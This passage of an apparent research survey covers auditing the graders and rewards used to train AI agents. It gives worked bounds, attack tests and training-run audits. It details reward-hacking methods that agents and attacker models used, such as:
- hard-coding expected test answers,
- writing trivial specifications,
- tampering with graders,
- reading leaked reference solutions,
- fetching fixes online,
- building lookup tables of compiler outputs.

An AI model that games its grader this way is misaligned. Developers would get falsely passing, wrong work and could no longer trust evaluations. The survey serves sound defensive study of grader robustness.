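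*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how much damage such errors can do over a long plan. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is also the highest possible return. A discount factor γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100. Let d be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the true probability of any next-step event and its probability under the auditor's model.

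The paper starts from a known result that the return of any policy differs between the two models by at most

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)d)

which we can rearrange as

L = h(h − 1) / (h − 1 + 1/d)

The same number, L, limits how badly the auditor's model and reality can disagree about a ranking. Suppose policy π scores more than ε above π′ in the model but more than ε below π′ in reality. These two gaps sum to more than 2ε. Their sum also equals the amount by which the model overrates π plus the amount by which it underrates π′, and each of those is at most L. So ε must be less than L, which means the two gaps cannot both exceed L.

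A model with d = 0.01 would be accurate by most standards. The limit is then 1 at a horizon of 11, about 50 of a possible 100 at a horizon of 100, and 909 of a possible 1,000 at a horizon of 1,000. To keep the limit at 1 with a horizon of 100, the auditor would need a model with errors of about 0.0001. The paper states the result as a safe horizon, the longest horizon that keeps inversions below a chosen size.

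To be sure that a certificate holds in reality, the auditor needs a gap of more than 2L between U(B) and I, because an unwanted plan might earn L more in reality than in the model, and the intended plan might earn L less. At a horizon of 100 with d = 0.01, the gap must exceed 99.5 out of a possible 100. If the auditor can run the intended plan in the real environment and measure its return, a gap of about 50 is enough.

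No formula using only h and d can give a tighter bound, because one pair of models reaches this one exactly. In both models, an agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a room and nothing once it leaves. One action always keeps it in the room, and the other makes it leave with probability d. The models differ in which action is the safe one. With h = 100 and d = 0.01, the safe action earns 100 and the risky one about 63 on average, so an agent that relies on the wrong model loses more than a third of its return.

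Most pairs are not this bad. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and a horizon of 10, the second model is a blend of the first with pure chance. The largest difference in probabilities is 0.14, so L is about 5.6 of a possible 10. Yet both models rank all the policies in the same order, so there is no inversion. An auditor who knows where the model is wrong, and not just by how much, may be able to prove a much tighter bound.

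Usually the auditor doesn't know d either. It is the worst error over all states and actions, whereas a learned model's validation error is an average over recorded ones. Planners exploited that difference in the studies by Bakshi and Bose and by Tian and colleagues. If the model is completely wrong about the effect of even one action in one state, d is 1 and L is h − 1, which rules out almost nothing.

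### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many coding agents train on a reward of 1 if their program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. A correct program earns the maximum reward, so I is 1. An upper bound of 1 on the reward of unwanted plans is therefore true but useless. Any upper bound below 1, even 0.99, would prove that no wrong program passes the tests, because a wrong program that passed would earn exactly 1.

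For an ordinary test suite, a better calculation can't lower the upper bound on unwanted return. Suppose ten tests check a function that should work on any list of numbers. A program that stores the ten expected answers and returns nonsense for every other list passes all of them. Such a program exists for any finite set of tests, so the highest return an unwanted program can get is 1. Hiding the tests makes this program hard for an agent to find, but a bound over all programs still includes it. An upper bound therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would find a wrong program that passes, which would be more useful to know.

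A formal verifier seems to avoid this problem, since it proves that a program meets a specification on every allowed input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. The verifier turns these into logical conditions and tries to prove them.

A sound verifier rules out wrong programs if a person gives it a correct and complete specification, but writing one by hand is slow. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs. They therefore trained language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs.

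A model was initially rewarded for writing specifications that had no syntax errors and that the verifier could prove. The proportion that passed rose considerably, but the proportion at least as strong as the reference specification kept falling. The model had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to write trivial specifications.

The verifier made no mistake here. It may fail to prove a true specification, but it never accepts one that the program violates. A specification that requires almost nothing is easy to satisfy, so making the verifier more accurate would not have removed this unintended high-reward plan.

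In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a function that returns the largest number in a list to explain the problem. The postcondition "true" is valid for every program. A less obvious example requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. This is also valid, but it would allow an answer of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

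Yan and colleagues fixed their reward by comparing each specification with a reference. A model earns the extra reward if its specification's precondition allows every input the reference allows and its postcondition implies the reference's. If the reference also requires the result to be a member of the list, the specification that allows 100 fails. With this reward, slightly fewer specifications passed the verifier, but their quality improved substantially.

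A model can still earn full reward with a weak specification if the reference it is compared with is equally weak. This could happen with the references Yan and colleagues used, because a language model wrote them and people checked only a sample.

Huang and colleagues don't need a reference for the reward itself. Their method runs the program on some inputs, changes the outputs to wrong ones, and counts how many of these wrong pairs a specification rejects. For the list function, they give four examples:

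| Input | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| empty list | −1 | 99 |

Suppose a specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. It rejects only the answer 3, so it scores 0.25. A specification that also requires the result to be in the list rejects the first three answers and scores 0.75. On programs unlike those in training, a model trained with this reward verified about 50 per cent more often than one trained only on examples, and its specifications scored about 26 per cent higher on completeness (both relative improvements).

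This reward again has the problem of finite tests. Suppose a specification requires 5 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and −1 for the empty list, but allows any answer for every other list. It is true of the program and rejects all four wrong pairs, so it would score 1, although it rules out almost as little as the specification "true". Huang and colleagues don't report that their models wrote specifications like this, and varied tests would make it harder to do so.

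Both methods also measure a specification by how well it describes the existing program. If the program has a bug, a specification that is perfect by this measure describes the bug too. An auditor needs to know what the designer wanted, and neither the program nor the verifier contains that information.

### Agents that can write code and use networks

The bounds so far require a list of the agent's actions and their effects. Such a list is impractical for an agent that can write and run programs, install software or send requests over a network. One such action can start another program with its own effects, and the outcome may depend on computers the auditor has never examined.

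The auditor can leave these effects out of the model, but then the bound doesn't cover any plan that uses them. Such plans have appeared in training runs, including ones in which the agent interferes with its own grader. Alternatively, the auditor can assume that a network request might lead to any state at all. The bound is then valid, but the possible states include one in which the score has been set to its maximum, so U(B) equals the highest possible reward.

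The safe-horizon theorem doesn't help here because it requires the model and reality to share a finite list of states and actions. For an agent that can write new programs, there is no such list that an auditor could use.

A sandbox, which cuts the agent off from the rest of the computer and the network, reduces the number of effects the auditor has to model. The bound then depends on the sandbox working as described. If the sandbox has a flaw the auditor doesn't know about, the model leaves out the most important actions, which are the ones that exploit the flaw.

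### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that researchers should try to overcome these difficulties instead of relying on tests. They propose a system with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For a certificate that U(B) is below I, the transition model serves as the world model, the description of B as the specification, and the linear program or proof checker as the verifier.

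The main argument for proofs is that tests cover only the situations someone tried, and a capable AI may behave differently in others. A proof covers every situation in the world model, and people can inspect its assumptions. AI systems could also do much of the work of finding proofs, since checking a proof is far easier.

Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, so any guarantee is only as good as the match between the two. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve biological and social systems that nobody can model accurately or, even with a good model, measure in enough detail at the start. He also doubts that a proof about a system would remain reliable after deployment without continual physical inspection.

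Supporters of the approach can accept the first point, because engineers already rely on calculations about imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. A world model doesn't have to be exact, since it can give ranges of probabilities or allow several outcomes where nobody knows which will happen. A monitor can also switch to a safer system when events don't match the model.

This is a good reply for narrow tasks. The taxiing aircraft had three state variables, a measured range of camera errors and a runway of known width, and the resulting proof was informative. For an open-ended agent, the bounds become loose again, because a model that allows for everything its author doesn't know also allows unwanted plans to earn the maximum. The approach can work for such agents only if someone finds a model that is cautious enough to be valid and still precise enough to exclude bad plans. So far nobody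 has shown one for an agent with general access to computers.

Software is probably the most favourable area, because a program is a system of symbols and Dickson's first objection is weaker there. Progress since 2024 includes the methods for training models to write specifications. On 300 programs that combine several functions, Yan and colleagues' best model wrote a specification that passed the verifier on its first attempt 14 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had produced the training data, did so 2.7 per cent of the time. That model dates from 2024, so newer ones may do much better. But the pass rate also rose when the specifications became trivial, so a higher figure would not by itself answer the objections.

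Auditors may learn more by proving narrow claims than by bounding an agent's total reward. For example, they could try to prove that the agent's programs can't write to the memory where the grader keeps the score. Such proofs are possible but take a lot of work. Yan and colleagues estimate that proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. A proof about the grader's memory would rule out one way of tampering with the score, but a program that stores the ten expected answers would still pass the tests.

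## Attack tests on the graders used to train coding agents

Upper bounds can't help with a grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so an auditor has to look for wrong work that passes. In an attack test, the auditor gives a language model a task and asks it to pass the grader without doing the task. The auditor then has to check every pass, because the model may have done the task properly anyway.

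A model asked to cheat may still solve the task legitimately, so not every pass in an attack test is an exploit. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to cheat on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the grader in 2,146 runs, but a judging model classified 1,027 of those as legitimate solutions. Counting every pass as an exploit would have almost doubled its exploit count. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judging model classified only 38 of 1,533 passes as legitimate.

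Using a model to judge passes is convenient, but the model relies partly on the attacker's written reasoning. With 5 per cent of legitimate runs wrongly flagged, GPT-5.4 caught 82 per cent of the exploits when it could read that reasoning and 44 per cent when it saw only the actions. Running the submitted work checks a pass without relying on the attacker's reasoning.

### Comparing each pass with the reference solution

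In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from two projects in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from open-source software. Each task has a reference solution and a set of tests that decide whether an agent's patch (a set of changes to the code) passes. Rajan checked passing patches by running them.

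1. The attacker reads the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it must not copy. It proposes up to three patches.
2. Rajan runs the tests on every patch in which the attacker has enough confidence.
3. If a passing patch changes the same lines in the same way as the reference, Rajan discards it.
4. For the other passing patches, a second model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the inputs that the issue describes. Rajan runs the script on the reference and on the patch, and counts the task as hackable if any result differs.

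The table gives the percentage of the 49 tasks in each category. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Some patch passes | A passing patch differs from the reference | It differs on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

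The newer attacker found more than twice as many hackable tasks as the older one, but each run missed some. It found 28, 29 and 28 in its three runs, and 35 different tasks across all three.

Comparing patches with the reference fix changed the results considerably. Sonnet 4 passed 3 of its 14 tasks only with the correct fix, so without the comparison its exploit rate would have been 28.6 per cent. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits", or 31 per cent, were the correct fix. When it could see part of the reference and was told to avoid it, only 6 of 141 were. A short correct fix is often also the shortest patch that passes. Rajan adds that the model may have memorised some fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

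A patch that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, however, because it may differ only in behaviour the task didn't specify. A person read the passing patches from Sonnet 4, and counting only those the reader considered hacks lowers the rate from 22.4 to 16.3 per cent. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8 per cent figure probably includes some harmless differences. The 21.8 per cent figure is a stricter measure. The attacker also had more information than an agent in training would have. The last row of the table is therefore more relevant to training, although the attacker in that row still saw the tests.

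Rajan also examined whether hackable tasks inflate published scores. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models passed the 28 hackable tasks from Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost the same, 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass in any way, so most of the difference seems to come from tasks that are easier to pass. When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs, hackable tasks still had a small extra advantage, which randomly chosen passable tasks would match only 1.4 per cent of the time.

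### Wrong patches that training data rewarded

An attack test shows what a grader would accept from a model that is trying to cheat. Rajan also looked at patches from agents that had not been told to cheat. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, was trained on 5,016 recorded runs, selected because their patches passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with their references.

- 60.7 per cent gave a different result on some input.
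- 19.4 per cent (169 patches) gave a different result on an input the issue describes.
- 6.9 per cent (60 patches) were wrong fixes, according to a model that reviewed the 169.

The reviewing model classified 91 of the 169 as harmless and 18 as uncertain. Some were harmless because results came in a different order, for instance, and in 15 of the harmless cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Even a difference on a stated input is therefore weak evidence that a patch is wrong, so the 21.8 per cent in the attack test calls for caution.

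A second model also classified 56 of the 60 fixes as wrong, along with 32 others. The rate is therefore 6.4 per cent if we count only the fixes both models classified as wrong, and 10.5 per cent if we count those either did. No person checked these classifications. The wrong fixes included patches that worked only for the cases in the tests, and one that left a login component without two of its security checks.

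The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4 per cent for the training data of another open agent, R2EGym-32B. The rate for Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces was 2.3 per cent, but Rajan reviewed that dataset more strictly, so the lower rate doesn't mean that its tests are better.

### Why repairs need the same check

A test added to a grader to reject an exploit can also reject the reference solution. Rajan had a model write such tests, and of the 105 that produced a clear result, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected the reference solution. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. If a grader includes a test that rejects the reference solution, the intended return I falls to zero.

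Another model judged whether each new test would block its exploit. Rajan then ran the tests, which could settle 61 of the "blocks" verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In one set of repairs, 7 of 8 hackable tasks were fixed according to the judge, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's own software also had a fault. In later runs, 19 of the 20 exploits it loaded for the model to block were not the ones that had passed the tests.

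The remedy is to run every new test on both the reference and the exploit, and keep the test only if the reference passes and the exploit fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data for SWE-agent-LM-32B.

### Wider audits of terminal tasks

Three audits cover many more tasks than Rajan's. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) report results for the same five collections of terminal tasks as Bercovich and colleagues. One of the five is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which many developers use to compare agents.

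| Audit | Tasks exploited | Share | Exploited in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 of 1,968 | 16% | 13 of 89 |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 of 1,860 | 18% | 14 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 409 of 1,860 | 22% | 47 of 89 |

These rates are not independent estimates. The three research teams share members, used the same three attacking models and reported the same number of exploit runs, 3,632. The teams appear to have counted the same set of attacks in different ways.

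Part of the difference comes from duplicate tasks. Two of the collections share 88 tasks and another pair shares 20, so only 1,860 of the 1,968 tasks are distinct. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the exploited tasks but not from the total. If they had removed them from both, their share of exploited tasks would be 17 per cent.

Both audits count 238 exploited tasks in SETA, the largest collection, but the count for the other four collections rises from 85 to 171, which raises the total from 323 to 409. Duplicates don't explain the rise, and the reason is unclear, so the figure of 47 out of 89 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 needs more caution than the earlier 13 or 14.

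In all three audits, a model decided which passes were exploits. People checked 49 of the tasks with a reported exploit and found no mistakes, which suggests that mistakes are rare. But if the model were wrong about 6 per cent of such tasks, a random sample of 49 would still contain no mistakes about one time in twenty.

These audits gave lower rates than Rajan's strongest attacker partly because their attackers saw only the task instructions, while Rajan's also saw the tests and part of the reference. The audits also counted a pass only if the judge labelled it a hack, not whenever behaviour differed.

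The results also depend on the attacking model's ability. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues gave several models three attempts at each of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Without seeing the grader's code, Claude Opus 5 exploited 87 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 37 per cent. When the models could read the code, Claude exploited 100 per cent and Gemini 95 per cent.

Some graders are also harder to exploit than others. On several newer benchmarks, Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt without the tests and one with them. The model exploited 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers had already spent 404 hours on repairs. A pass counted as an exploit only if Rajan had a new test or corrected grader that accepted the reference solution and rejected the attack. Another 35 tasks in SWE-bench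 Pro V2 had passing patches that Rajan could not classify.

### How far hardening lowers attack success

Zhong and colleagues automate the repair using models in three roles. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to reject it, and a solver attempts the task legitimately to check that correct work still passes. The cycle then repeats with the changed grader. Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the finished graders.

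On 77 terminal tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39 to 17 per cent. For attacks based on already published exploits, it fell only from 50 to 39 per cent. The share of ordinary attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent, because some repaired graders rejected valid solutions.

Some tasks can't be repaired this way. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and from inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

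A low attack rate can be misleading unless the test also measures how many legitimate solutions the grader accepts. On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, the attack rate fell from 76 per cent to zero, but the final grader also rejected every legitimate solution in the test. Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. The reference did not use the standard method for loading custom code, and the grader blocked that method. The fixer then relaxed two of its defences in response to these failures, after which 98 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate solutions passed and the attack rate stayed at zero.

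Zeng and colleagues first move the grader to a separate sandbox and copy over only the files it needs for grading. They then run up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. Each repair must pass a review, the repaired grader must accept all the legitimate solutions collected so far, and a fresh solver must be able to complete the task. Hardening with GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $1.45 per task. The table gives the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

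| Grader | Legitimate attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After all repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation alone stopped most of the published exploits, many of which tamper with the software the grader runs on. It did little against an attacker that could read the grader's code and look for gaps in its checks. After all the repairs, such an attacker still exploited 72 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. An agent in training usually can't read the code, but it may learn much of what the grader checks from thousands of scored attempts.

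Searching for new attacks after each repair worked better than repairing the grader once. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then made a single repair, under the same checks, 83.3 per cent of attacks made with access to the grader's code still succeeded, compared with 63.1 per cent after repeated repairs. On one task, the attacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare results. After the fixer replaced the function, a new attack overwrote the replacement. A single repair would have missed that weakness because the first repair introduced it.

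### Counting misses with planted exploits

When an attack fails, the auditor can't tell whether the grader is sound or the attacker missed an exploit. If the auditor has planted an exploit, each run that doesn't use it is a miss.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with text games. The designer adds exploits and writes a rule for each that returns 1 if the agent's action uses the exploit and 0 otherwise, so no person or model has to interpret the agent's behaviour. In some games the agent could open a file containing the answer, and in others it could exploit a bug in the game's code. Averaged over 12 models, agents used the answer file in 12.7 per cent of runs and the bug in 34.8 per cent. An auditor who watched only one run would therefore usually not have seen the agent use the exploit.

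Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks. They put the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder that the agent could open, and a program recorded every access. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 30 of the 87 tasks where its run finished, so an auditor who relied on those runs would have missed the leak in the other 57. After a general warning against unintended solutions, the model opened the files in 14 of 88 tasks, and the auditor would have missed the leak in 74. The same warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 48 to 60 per cent.

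These agents were trying to complete the tasks, not audit them, so a dedicated attacker would probably miss fewer flaws. Researchers could use the same environments to test such an attacker, or a judging model that reads the runs.

The method records only planted exploits, so an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest. A miss rate for one kind of exploit also may not apply to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task description, but on at most 2 per cent in EvilGenie.

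### Searching written rules for known loopholes

Past regulations offer another way to count misses, because legislators and companies have already found and closed many of their loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real rules, such as drug-patent law and airline ticket conditions, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds.

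A language model reads the rules and the scoring method and writes a plan, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model simulates the outcome and scores it, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to write plans that score higher. After each round, the system adds a rule against each loophole that worked.

Recall is the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploits. The table compares reinforcement learning with three methods that search for as long but don't train the model.

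| Search method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans written in one batch | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompts that include the new rules | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, where 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. But it missed 39 per cent of the known loopholes, and in the invented worlds it did worse than writing many plans.

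The recall on real rules may be inflated. The untrained model found 54 per cent of these loopholes in one batch, and some of them could have appeared in its original training text. Broad plans can also earn credit for many loopholes. In the airline example, one plan combined several known ways of paying less and matched nine of the ten amendments. People agreed with the judging model on 93 of 100 sampled matches, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judging model may give broad plans too much credit.

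The new rules did not stop the search from finding more loopholes. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the systems, most reached their highest score early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of a plan without fixing its cause, so later plans used the same mechanism in words that complied with the ban. For example, if the designer forbids the cleaning robot to empty its bag but still gives a reward of 3 for each act of vacuuming, a robot that can carry in soil from the garden can still gain reward by repeatedly bringing soil in and vacuuming it up.

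Multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on recall. When Liu and colleagues prompted the trained model to review its own plans, it classified only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploits.

### What a failed attack leaves open

If an attack produces a wrong patch that passes, anyone can run the patch again to confirm that the grader has a fault, regardless of how strong the attacker was or what help it had. A failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't find such a patch with the information and number of attempts it had.

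Rajan's tests of Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks require scientific results, show that an attacker can miss weaknesses in graders. The attacker, Sonnet 5.5, had up to an hour for each task and exploited none of the 61 it finished. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 tasks, damaged them with a simple program that scaled numbers, added noise or deleted data, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One of them checked only each table's row count and lowest value. Sonnet 5.5 had finished four of those five tasks without finding the weakness.

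More attempts by the same attacker don't always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked one KernelBench task 49 times without seeing the grader's code and never found a particular way to falsify the speed measurement. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash found it twice when it could read the code.

A small number of attempts is even weaker evidence of whether an agent will exploit a task during training. Of the 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 could exploit before Zeng and colleagues hardened them, 201 withstood three further attempts each. Suppose that each attempt on one of those 201 tasks still has a 1 per cent chance of success. Three attempts would all fail 97 per cent of the time, but an agent that tried the task 500 times during training would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding the exploit, and each success would make it more likely to use the exploit again.

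## What training runs reveal after the audit

Developers who audit their graders and then monitor the training run can find some of what the audit missed. In 2026, Xiaomi and General Reasoning each published an account of both stages.

### Screening until the attacker finds nothing

Xiaomi describes its screening in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models that it trained mainly on coding tasks. In early experiments, agents had cheated on tasks that asked them to fix a known bug in open-source software. One agent installed a newer release of the program it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. Others downloaded the corrected file or looked up the original discussion of the bug.

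Before the main run, Xiaomi screened its environments, meaning the tasks together with their software and graders, in four steps.

1. One agent attempted each coding task four times. A second agent judged the results against the task description, to find tests that accepted wrong work or rejected correct work.
2. Xiaomi deleted anything that might reveal a solution, such as build logs, caches and later versions in a project's history, and restricted network access.
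3. A "hack agent" searched for remaining exploits, starting with the kinds seen in early experiments.
4. Xiaomi repaired what the hack agent found and ran it again, until it found no exploit in any environment.

The hack agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had never seen in training and kept finding more after each clean-up. Zeng and colleagues found the same thing when they alternated attacks and repairs.

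The environments entered training with no known exploit, but monitoring during training still found weaknesses to repair. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the run for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a share just under 2 per cent would mean almost 500 confirmed hacks per step.

The true share could be higher than the recorded share. Xiaomi's grader confirms a hack when it has evidence that a solution depends on a leaked or outside answer, so it may miss a wrong patch that passes because the tests are weak. Nobody knows what fraction of hacks the grader catches. If it caught 44 per cent, as GPT-5.4 did from actions alone in Bercovich and colleagues' test, a recorded share of 2 per cent would mean a true share of about 4.5 per cent.

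It is also unclear how much the screening contributed to the low figure, because Xiaomi used other measures against cheating and reports no comparison run on unscreened environments. It had trained the models on examples in which they notice they are about to cheat and change course. It also told agents not to retrieve existing solutions, and it set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero.

The closest thing to a comparison is a pair of smaller runs, one with the grader that inspects attempts during training and one without. Agents trained without the grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed settings specifically for the evaluation, while those trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the task. Xiaomi gives no figures for this difference, so its size is unknown.

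### Faults found while Avalon-M1 trained

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer list of faults. Researchers at General Reasoning used 147 environments to train a model to work in teams of up to nine agents. They had audited the environments before the run, but still merged 305 fixes during it, across 114 repositories (the code projects that contain the environments).

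Zarov and colleagues found the faults by auditing the training logs every one to three days. In each audit, they looked for impossible events, such as two final results in one session, and for high crash rates. They also looked for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. They reconstructed the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did.

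The table gives the faults they classify as reward hacks. One environment can appear in several rows.

| Fault | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is shown the reference | Feedback lists the hidden tests by name | 60 |
| A constant answer scores well | An interpreter prints "error" for every input | 16 |
| Another program does the work | A server supposedly written in Rust runs a Python server | 15 |
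| The agent can recover the solution | A project's history contains the later fix | 14 |
| The reward is badly designed | Losing play earns as much as winning play | 11 |
| The agent stores the answers | A compiler looks up outputs in a table | 2 |

Many of the 305 fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks or agents that interfered with one another's files, so 305 is not the number of loopholes that the first audit missed. In 23 repositories, the fixes dealt with problems such as defences that blocked honest work. Zarov and colleagues still conclude that the agents' behaviour, not code review, first revealed many kinds of fault.

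Some of these faults would have been easy to find before training. In one task, agents had to write a graphics driver, and in 93 per cent of the visible test cases for compiling small graphics programs, the correct result was a failed compilation. The three best scores were between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80 per cent of each came from always reporting failure. The best genuine driver scored 0.37. An auditor can catch this by submitting programs that do nothing, always fail or always give the same answer, and checking whether they score about zero. Zarov and colleagues now build such checks into their tests.

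Other exploits are harder to anticipate. One task asked agents to write a C compiler and gave them the test programs and an existing compiler, gcc, which they needed for the final stages of building a program. The designers had foreseen that an agent might store gcc's outputs, so the grader also used copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent built a table of gcc's outputs, indexed in a way that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. More thorough alterations made the table fail on 98.6 per cent of programs, but Zarov and colleagues consider newly written test programs the only complete fix.

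Agents often found another shortcut after one was closed. Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the project histories in OpenSWE, a collection of coding tasks, but agents in 24 of 66 sessions then fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Zarov and colleagues also used a set of MiMo coding tasks and found that 519 of 2,698 still contained the solution on another branch of the project's history. This is probably Xiaomi's public set, which has about 3,000 coding tasks. Xiaomi may not have screened these tasks in the same way as those in its own run, so the leak doesn't prove that the hack agent missed it. Still, the tasks need to be checked even when another team has described how it cleaned them.

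Neither company's figures give a miss rate for audits. Xiaomi counts attempts, while Zarov and colleagues count repositories. Both companies are reporting on their own work.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to grade tasks such as answering email. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested such a grader on 450 runs of agents using simulated phone apps. People had labelled each run as a success or a failure, and only 53 per cent of the runs the grader accepted were real successes.

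They also built a verifier that relies less on a model's judgement. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of required actions. Details such as contact identifiers must match exactly, and actions must happen in a valid order and on time. A language model judges only flexible content, such as the wording of a message. The verifier accepted 95 per cent of successful runs, and 99 per cent of the runs it accepted were real successes.

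Froger and colleagues also report "judge-hacking", in which an agent gets past the judge without doing the task properly, and the verifier includes checks against it. However, the 99 per cent figure comes from a fixed set of runs. Training an agent against the verifier would reward it for finding the remaining errors, just as planners found errors in reward models that had done well on held-out comparisons.

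### Finding when a shortcut first appears

A developer who knows when reward hacking began can return to an earlier version of the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detector can find that moment by planting known biases in a reward. One language-model judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 to the score if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

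Wang and colleagues recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see how much of it came from the planted bias. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two kinds of task with four biases each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

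| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Following instructions | Particular layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Health advice | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
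| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

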